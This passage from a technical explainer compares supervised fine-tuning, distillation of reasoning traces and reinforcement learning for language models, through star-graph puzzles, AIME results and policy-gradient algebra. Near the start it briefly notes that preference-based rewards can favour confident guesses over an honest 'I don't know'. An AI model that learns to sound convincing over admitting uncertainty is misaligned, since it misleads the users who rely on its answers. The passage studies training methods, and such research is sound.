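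Gao's claim therefore holds for RL with a suitable reward, but not with the reward that developers most often use for reasoning. Even a suitable reward can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. Goldberg points out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, and suggests teaching the phrase by SFT first. Schulman similarly assigned SFT to teaching a model how to express doubt and RL to teaching it when to do so.

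These experiments also rely on questions with known answers. For most conversations, developers have to use human preferences instead, and Schulman doubted that these were good enough. A ranking of two answers doesn't record how much better one is, and annotators may lack the information to check a claim. They tend to approve of what sounds convincing, so a confident guess can still get a higher reward than an honest "I don't know".

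## What is lost when only the finished answer is copied

Text often leaves out how its author got to the result. A published proof gives the argument that worked but not the failed attempts before it, and the record of a chess game lists the moves the players made but not the ones they considered and rejected. Here the model may have every fact it needs and lack only the reasoning that led to the result, unlike in the example of the support worker's screen, where it lacked a fact.

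### Teacher forcing

In training, a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast, because a network can process every position in a text at once.

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue that under teacher forcing, the correct earlier tokens given to the model in training can reveal so much of the answer that it never learns to work the answer out. This is separate from the usual worry about teacher forcing, which is that the model never practises continuing its own mistakes.

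### The star-graph puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a puzzle about a star-shaped graph, which has a central node and several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. A small one might have these two arms:

12 → 45 → 8 → 31

12 → 70 → 26 → 5

The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and the target, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the target. If the target is 31, the answer is 12, 45, 8, 31.

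The only hard choice is the first step, from 12 to either 45 or 70. The simplest way to choose is to work backwards from 31: 8 leads to 31, and 45 leads to 8, so the path must start with 45.

With teacher forcing, the model can predict the rest of the path without doing this. When it predicts 8, it has already been given the correct 45 and only needs to find the link that starts with 45. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

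Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to trace the path backwards only from the first step, which gives very little guidance. Suppose tracing the path takes four operations, and the model has ten candidates for each, only one of them right. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible procedures, and one with three correct operations out of four does no better than a guess. If the training text showed the result of each operation, the model could learn the operations separately, with only 4 × 10 = 40 possibilities to try. For 20 operations, the numbers are 10²⁰ and 200. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a more general version of this argument, without a formal proof. The argument doesn't apply to a model that already tends to repeat one operation at every step, because it would have only ten procedures to try.

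They trained each of three networks on 200,000 graphs until it could reproduce the training answers, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, the standard design for language models. One was small and trained from scratch, and the other was GPT-2 large, which had already been pretrained. The third network, Mamba, has a different design and was also trained from scratch. The table gives the percentage of paths each network got right when every arm had four nodes beyond the centre.

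| Training | Network | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Small transformer | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Teacher forcing | GPT-2 large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Teacher forcing | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Whole path at once | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole path at once | GPT-2 large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Whole path at once | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path written backwards | Small transformer | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
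| Path written backwards | GPT-2 large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Path written backwards | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, all three networks did about as well as picking an arm at random, but they had learned the shortcut. When given a random first step, they followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

To remove the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless marker, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 large then solved most of the puzzles, and it learned the nodes nearest the target first. But the other networks mostly couldn't learn even the training examples this way, and GPT-2 large also failed when the arms had 19 nodes.

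Writing the path backwards, from target to centre, worked for all three networks. Each step is then a single lookup, and the text includes the intermediate steps that the forward answer leaves out.

### A failure to learn, not a build-up of errors

Yann LeCun's argument about long outputs is about how small errors add up in a model that predicts each token well. In the star-graph puzzle, the model has never learned to predict the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the small transformer the correct first step, its accuracy on the rest of the path barely fell, even on very long arms.

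Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning doesn't rule out this failure. It requires many demonstrations relative to the network's flexibility, and a network that can memorise the answers to 200,000 graphs is too flexible for the guarantee to mean much.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that no checking program could recover a plan the model never learned. That is true of the plan, but a program could still find the right answer here by having the model try each arm and keeping the path that ends at the target. This would be impractical for problems with many choices at each of many steps.

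Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with fiction. A novelist may decide that a traitor is really a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model that reads the story in order can predict the explanation from the chapters before it, without learning that the author had to plan the explanation first. They didn't test this idea or any very large models. In their one other experiment, on three-digit addition, a model trained to predict all the digits of the answer at once needed fewer examples than one trained the ordinary way.

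### Is the shortcut really to blame?

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) and *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) both report that ordinary next-token training does no better than chance on new graphs. They differ mainly on how far the failure extends.

Frydenlund (2025) also found, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, that small transformers couldn't learn the original puzzle, even with 100 million fresh examples and only nine nodes. But they could learn it by ordinary next-token prediction after small changes to the training data, such as mixing arms of different lengths or naming a random node on the arm as the target instead of always the last one. Both changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone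 can't explain the failure.

Frydenlund argues that the model needs easier versions of the problem to build on. If the target is sometimes only two links from the centre, the model can learn to trace two links, then three. Frydenlund concludes that the failure probably won't affect complex tasks nearly as much. This is plausible for web text, which contains easy and hard versions of most kinds of problem. However, none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs got larger.

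Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the shortcut completely by training models to name only the first step. Each model saw arms of one length, so it had no easier cases to learn from. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to beat chance on arms of three nodes but not four, which agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning, succeeded on arms of up to only five nodes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded on arms of up to seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

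When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Without writing out the path, models could carry out a longer procedure than they could discover in training. No model learned anything from training on arms of six nodes, yet the best one trained on shorter arms did better than chance on arms of eight. The main obstacle was therefore finding the procedure when the training text showed only its result. Newer models may manage more unwritten steps, but the comparison between training with and without the written path is the clearest evidence that written working matters, because the task stayed the same.

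### Predicting several tokens ahead

Developers can also change what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict tokens further ahead during training, but the trained model still writes one token at a time. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on a star graph with two arms. They prove that, in a simplified network, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the target and the second to trace the link back from it.

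The benefit varied a lot on other tasks. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, which asks for a way to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues also tried a graph that branches at every node, so that the earlier correct nodes no longer reveal the next one. Ordinary training then started to work, but multi-token prediction usually still did better.

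Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens doesn't reliably fix this problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), small models trained this way failed on a star graph with five arms of length five. A model trained to predict the order in which later tokens would appear solved it perfectly.

Diffusion language models avoid the problem in another way, because they can fill in blanks in any order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that such models fill in the path from the target back to the centre. Models that write from left to right could learn the puzzle too, partly because they were trained to predict the description of the graph as well as the answer, but the number of examples they needed grew much faster with the size of the graph. When both kinds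 of model had to name only the first step, they needed similar numbers of examples. The diffusion models' advantage therefore came from being able to write the steps in the easier order.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, many developers tried to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested how well this worked, using base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online.

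Imitating ChatGPT seemed to work very well at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model wrote lists where ChatGPT did and matched its answers in length, and the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But in one example, it explained a reinforcement learning algorithm in ChatGPT's style and got the explanation completely wrong.

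On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitation models did worse than they had before the fine-tuning. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Imitation helped when the training data closely matched the test, so it can transfer a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved general ability far more than training on additional ChatGPT answers. They argue that a model gets its knowledge mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it how to present that knowledge. They also repeat John Schulman's warning about training a model on answers it doesn't know.

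### Copying the working as well

The answers in that study were mostly finished explanations. By 2025, developers could also copy from reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working, including false starts and checks, before they answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to its base model, without SFT, and raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, a version with further training, reached 79.8%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller student models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, without applying reinforcement learning to them.

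One of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, got 72.6% on the same competition. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, it got 47.0%. Imitation did much better, but the student was copying solutions that RL had already taught a far larger model to find. The comparison shows that copying a good method of reasoning is easier than discovering it, at least for a model of this size.

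*DAPO* (2025) reports 50% from the same base model, using a better RL recipe than DeepSeek's and half as many training steps. That is still far below 72.6%, so DeepSeek's recipe wasn't the main problem.

The students can also learn from very few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's worked solutions and compared the result with three models that other teams had trained from the same base by RL.

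| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| SFT on R1's worked solutions | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| RL, DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% |
| RL, ORZ | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| RL, SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% |

The 920 problems came from earlier years of the AIME, so the student had trained on very similar questions. This may have inflated its scores.

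Two other projects got similar results with about as little data. For *s1* (2025), researchers chose 1,000 problems from a collection of 59,000 and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The fine-tuned model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, and 57% when software made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. *LIMO* (2025) describes the same approach with about 800 examples.

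With much more data, students come close to R1. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports 75.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 79.2% for a 72-billion-parameter model, both trained only by SFT, compared with 79.8% for R1.

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences between these scores mean little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports new tests of several models that developers made by applying RL to R1's smallest student. Most were not significantly better than that student. The gap of more than 25 points between DeepSeek's student and its RL-trained counterpart is much harder to attribute to chance.

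Imitation failed in 2023 with answers that lacked working and succeeded in 2025 with answers that included it, but the working may not explain the difference, because the later base models were also larger and better, and the tests were different. Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, and written reasoning can't supply a fact that the student never learned. In mathematics, most of the difficulty lies in choosing and combining steps, which written working can show. Xu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for the value of working because it doesn't have these confounders.

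The student also has to be able to carry out the steps. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' small student learned more from a weaker teacher whose writing resembled its own than from a very strong one. The form of the working matters too. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that small models trained to find shortest paths were more confident when they learned from inefficient working than from efficient working.

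### Did a thousand examples teach anything new?

LIMO suggests that its examples mostly drew out abilities the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. On this view, pretraining had taught the model the mathematics, and the worked solutions taught it to reason at length, check its results and try another approach when stuck. This would also explain the 2023 results, since imitation can't draw out facts that pretraining never taught.

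The scores fit this explanation fairly well. With 920 examples, Qwen2.5-32B went from 16.8% to 61.2% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek used nearly 900 times as many and reached 72.6%. The smaller set therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain that DeepSeek's did, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems. It seems unlikely that 920 solutions could teach a model that much mathematics from scratch.

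But written working can do more than elicit abilities a model already has. In the star-graph experiments, the small transformer and Mamba started untrained, so they had no hidden ability to draw out, yet they learned to solve the puzzle when the answers showed the steps in the right order. They needed 200,000 examples rather than a thousand. Copying written working can therefore teach a new procedure with enough examples, but a very small set probably works only when pretraining has already taught most of the steps.

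A direct test would pretrain several base models on data that differed only in how much mathematics it included, then fine-tune each on the same thousand solutions. If fine-tuning mostly elicits reasoning the models learned in pretraining, the gain should shrink sharply as the amount of mathematics falls. Whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning or also mostly elicits existing reasoning is a separate dispute.

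## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ on the same task

DeepSeek's student model, trained to copy R1's solutions, did better than its counterpart trained with RL. But R1 had itself been trained with RL, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data's source. We can begin to separate these effects by looking at what each method does to a model in a single training step.

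### The two gradients

For a prompt x and a complete answer y, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes y. The two methods adjust the model along different gradients:

SFT: the average of ∇log p(y | x) over recorded answers

RL: the average of r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x) over the model's own answers

Here r is the reward, and researchers call the RL formula the policy gradient. SFT trains the model on answers someone else wrote and weights them equally, while RL trains it on answers it currently generates and weights each one according to its reward.

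RL can also learn from bad answers, but only if their weight isn't zero. Developers usually make it nonzero by subtracting a baseline from the reward. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the model answers each prompt several times. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so answers that are worse than average get a negative weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, in which every answer has a weight of 1.

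Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. This is because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own answers:

Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇1 = 0

Suppose a model has four possible answers to "What is 15% of 80?", and the training data contains one of them. Suppose also that each answer is a single action with its own raw score, which the software converts into a probability. The last two columns show how each method changes the scores in one step.

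| Answer | Right? | Probability | SFT | RL, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 12" | Yes | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| "0.15 × 80 = 12" (recorded) | Yes | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.06 |
| "80 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.3" | No | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| "80 − 15 = 65" | No | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

SFT raises the recorded answer's score by 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, and lowers every other answer's score by that answer's own probability. It therefore lowers the score of the answer that adds 10% and 5%, which is correct but wasn't recorded. RL changes each answer's score by p × (r − 0.4), where r is the answer's reward and 0.4 is the model's average reward. This raises the scores of both correct answers, but raises the one that was already more likely by three times as much.

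In practice, RL works from a few samples. Suppose the model writes four answers: the right one that adds 10% and 5%, "80 ÷ 15" twice, and "80 − 15" once. The mean reward is 0.25, so the right answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25, before dividing by the standard deviation. The multiplication answer's score doesn't change, because the model didn't write it.

If all four samples are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. That happens 13% of the time here. With a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time, it would happen in 92% of groups of eight. SFT doesn't have this problem, because the data always supplies an answer. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid methods that give the model the opening of a recorded solution, applying SFT to that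 opening and RL to the model's continuation.

### Training on one's own right answers

In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, so this is behaviour cloning in form. But if the answers come from the current model, the update is also a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls this version 1–0 Reinforce.

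The match is exact only while the samples come from the current model. If developers keep training on one batch, the model soon copies an older version of itself. In the percentage example, a model that fitted the kept answers perfectly would never be wrong. It would add 10% and 5% three-quarters of the time and multiply otherwise, because it originally wrote those two answers in a ratio of 3 to 1.

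Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible change that makes the model always right. They measure change by KL divergence, Σ q log (q/p), the same formula as the excess loss in the "Canberra" example. Here the divergence from the original model is log (1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on the recorded answer alone would eventually make the model always multiply, for a divergence of log (1/0.1), or 2.30.

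They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the closest always-right policy that the network can represent. Ordinary RL only approximates this. In the table, RL raises the probability of the more likely right answer faster than that of the other, so the more likely answer's share of the probability on right answers would grow beyond three-quarters.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that leaving out the wrong answers makes the objective reward the model for staying close to the data. This limits how much the model can improve before someone samples from it again.

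### A lower bound on the RL objective

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods in another way. Suppose that an earlier policy p₀ wrote the answers and a curator kept only the good ones, those with a reward of 1. With u for the ratio p/p₀, the current model's success rate is

Σ p r = Σ p₀ r u ≥ Σ p₀ r (1 + log u)

The inequality holds because u is never less than 1 + log u. Only the term Σ p₀ r log p on the right-hand side depends on the current model, and this term is the SFT objective on the kept answers. SFT on curated data therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate that RL would maximise directly.

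The bound is exact only when the model hasn't changed. In the percentage example, the success rate and the bound both start at 0.4. After full training on the kept answers, the success rate is 1, but the bound is only 0.4 × (1 + log 2.5), or about 0.77. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write out this kind of bound in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* and explain that it loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data.

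Qin and Springenberg tighten the lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective by giving more weight to answers that are more likely under the current model than under the earlier one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Qin and Springenberg keep these weights between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg's method scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME.

### A reward that depends on the model

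Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own answers. The recorded answer has a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model writes it, and every other answer has a reward of zero. In the percentage example, the model writes the recorded answer 10% of the time, so the reward is 10, and 0.1 × 10 gives the weight of 1 that SFT puts on that answer. A recorded answer with a probability of one in a thousand would have a reward of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that these huge rewards make SFT unstable and cause it to overfit unlikely answers.

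The algebra is right, but the diagnosis is overstated. In SFT, developers train the model directly on the recorded answer instead of waiting for the model to write it, so the huge rewards never occur in training. In the table, the recorded answer's score rises by 0.90, and it could not rise by more than 1, however unlikely the answer was.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the same rewriting that SFT is a special case of RL. However, the 1/p term falls as the answer becomes more likely, whereas an ordinary reward doesn't change with the model. This is why SFT stops at 70–30 in the "Canberra" example, while RL continues to 100%.

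Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's update by the model's own probability for that token. The update becomes p ∇log p, the same as in Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of imitation to RL with one-token episodes. DFT therefore also favours the most common continuation instead of matching the frequencies in the data.

"On the Generalization of SFT: A Reinforcement Learning Perspective with Reward Rectification" compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) on five models, using 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five tests rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. But the test answers were sampled at temperature 1, which favours a method that concentrates probability on likely tokens. Testing the SFT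 models at a low temperature as well would show how much of DFT's advantage comes from the sampling temperature.

DFT did worse than SFT on medical questions. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, and its average score rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with SFT but fell to 29.2% with DFT. One likely reason is that a model gives low probability to facts it hasn't learned, so DFT barely trains on them. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to DFT for moving away from the original model, the score rose to 42.0%.

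### Imitating whole sequences

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward that would explain them and trains the policy to maximise that reward. This can help in unfamiliar situations, just as an apprentice who works out what a chef is trying to achieve can cope with a missing ingredient better than one who has memorised the chef's movements.

Wulfmeier and colleagues apply this to language models by adding a term based on temporal difference learning, the method in Sutton's chess example, to the usual log loss. The log loss scores each token separately, while the added term connects each token to what follows it. On fixed SFT datasets, without sampling new answers, their method performed well on the tasks and kept the model's outputs more varied.

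In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary SFT is a special case of one inverse RL method, so an SFT model contains an implicit reward for each token. They extracted this reward and used it for further RL, and the resulting models did better than the original SFT models on instruction-following tests.

A reward inferred from demonstrations can only reflect what the demonstrators seem to have wanted. If they often wrote "Sydney", the inferred reward will favour "Sydney". Inverse RL can make imitation account for the later consequences of a choice, but it can't replace a program that checks the answer.

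### Which method generalises better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) turned the claim that RL generalises better into a slogan. The paper compared SFT and RL on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, under the rules given in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

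| Test with changed rules | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text, share of steps right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images, share of steps right | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL's gain in the card game was small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Accuracy under the changed rules rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. RL also needed some SFT first, because the original model's responses rambled and the program couldn't find an answer in them to reward. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

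In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and found a simpler cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a prompt asked for numbers or letters instead, the SFT model never succeeded.

Lin and colleagues then asked the model to give its moves as numbers but scored its answers by the old names, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. SFT had taught it to solve Sokoban, but also to ignore an instruction that had never varied in training. They therefore gave the moves random names in each training example, and in some runs also trained on written reasoning. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

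| Training | Original task | Moves named by letters | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| RL after a little SFT | 90% | 76% | 10% |

Varied names solved the problem of new instructions, and written reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with RL is less convincing because RL reached only 43% on the original task in this experiment, which used a Llama model. The written reasoning also came from a newer 8-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL.

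The largest challenge to the slogan comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse than RL on the other kinds of reasoning. SFT did better when the answers came from the RL-trained model than when they came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and better still with a 70–30 mixture of answers from the two models.

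RL had used eight answers per problem, so Hou and colleagues also gave SFT more data. With about 39,000 examples, matching the number of correct answers RL had produced, SFT generalised almost as well as RL. With 138,000, matching the total number of RL answers, it generalised equally well. It generalised better when a tenth of those 138,000 examples came from Qwen3-14B and the rest from the RL-trained model.

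About 98,000 of the 138,000 examples were wrong, and SFT trained the model to imitate them as if they were right. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contained useful steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarely used solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks.

They prove, for a very simple network, that RL learns every valid method while SFT learns only those that are common enough in its data. But that network starts out equally likely to use each method, whereas a pretrained model is much more likely to use some than others. As the percentage example shows, RL reinforces the answers the model is already likely to give.

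Some apparent failures to generalise may be formatting errors. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten possible answers, the model scored 9.2 before training, 45.7 after RL and 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Random guessing would score about 10, so a score of 1.1 suggests the grading program often couldn't find an answer in the expected form.

### What the model forgets

SFT also caused more catastrophic forgetting than RL in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. They separately trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests fell substantially after SFT, most of all when the new task was mathematics, but barely changed after RL. The pattern was the same for a robot model learning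 to pick up a can.

Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. The best measure of this was KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one above, which is the new model's excess log loss when predicting the original model's answers. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, whichever method had caused the change, and 71% in the language model experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger change on one task damages performance on others.

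In the digit experiment, a network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused the same amount as RL. So the extra forgetting from SFT comes from training on recorded answers that are far from what the model would have written, rather than from the SFT loss by itself.

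To find out whether wrong answers matter, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other sources' answers | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. This contradicts a 2025 study by Song Lai and colleagues, which had credited the wrong answers with reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only one task and a small model, so the question needs more evidence.

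### Why RL should help at all

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RL's success is puzzling in theory. They mainly consider RL from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those choices do, and the policy adds none by sampling its own answers. Training the policy directly on the choices should therefore work just as well.

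If training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and policy are equally flexible, the two routes provably lead to the same policy. A similar result has been proved for SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer recorded answers to its own. A simple version of SPIN has the same average update as supervised fine-tuning, because lowering the probability of all the model's own answers with equal weight has no effect on average.

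In practice, RL usually does better than supervised fine-tuning. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries, using the same optimisation method for both approaches. They found evidence against several explanations, including that RL merely keeps the model closer to where it started. The best supported explanation was that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. For instance, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. A model can learn a simple checker accurately from limited data, and RL then has to consider only policies that score highly with that checker.

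If this is right, RL should help little on tasks where writing a good answer is as easy as recognising one. RL with verifiable rewards can also help more directly, because the rewards can carry information that wasn't in any demonstration, such as test results on code the model has just written.

### A preregistered comparison

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling, and registered the main hypotheses and the criterion for success before any training. The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers, such as keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and finding the median. Both methods trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same problems. With the easy and mixed sets of 100 problems, each method also used 19,200 sampled answers. A third set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved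 in one to seven of eight attempts.

Rejection sampling drew all its answers from the base model before training, whereas GRPO drew new ones at every step. For each set of problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling and only one for GRPO, so GRPO probably didn't lead because rejection sampling was poorly tuned. Each figure is the average of three runs. The base model scored 67.3% before training.

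| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Rejection sampling hardly improved on the untrained model. Most of the answers it kept came from easy problems, and only 595 of the 7,961 in the mixed set came from hard ones. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed set came from hard test problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. GRPO doesn't update the model on a problem when all eight answers agree. By the end of training, the answers agreed in more than 60% of the groups, so the remaining updates came from problems the model hadn't yet mastered.

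*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that this automatic selection explains RL's advantage in models that handle images and text, and that SFT on well-chosen data can close the gap. Chaudhry expected the same, but restricting rejection sampling to problems the model sometimes solved didn't help.

Three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing new answers from the latest version of the model, reached 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO learning from wrong answers, refreshing its data 300 times instead of three, using a larger learning rate or drawing more samples on this problem set. The experiment used one artificial task and one small model, and re-running a test on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

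Chaudhry also cites two 2025 studies, by Wei Xiong and colleagues and by Soumya Rani Samineni and colleagues, in which filtered fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO. In both, the model wrote new answers at every iteration, and Xiong's team had about 860,000 problems to draw on. The results are compatible if old data and too few problems are the main limits on rejection sampling.

### When the training data match

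| What SFT trained on | Result compared with RL |
|---|---|
| Recorded answers with one fixed set of rules (Chu) | Far behind under new rules |
| One correct answer per problem from the RL-trained model (Hou) | Equal in mathematics, behind elsewhere |
| As many answers per problem as RL used (Hou) | About equal |
| Answers from an RL-trained model, digit task (Shenfeld) | Equal forgetting |
| The base model's own right answers, drawn once (Chaudhry) | 8 to 11 points behind |
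| The same, redrawn three times (Chaudhry) | 8 points behind |
| The current model's own right answers, redrawn throughout (Shenfeld) | Similar learning and forgetting |

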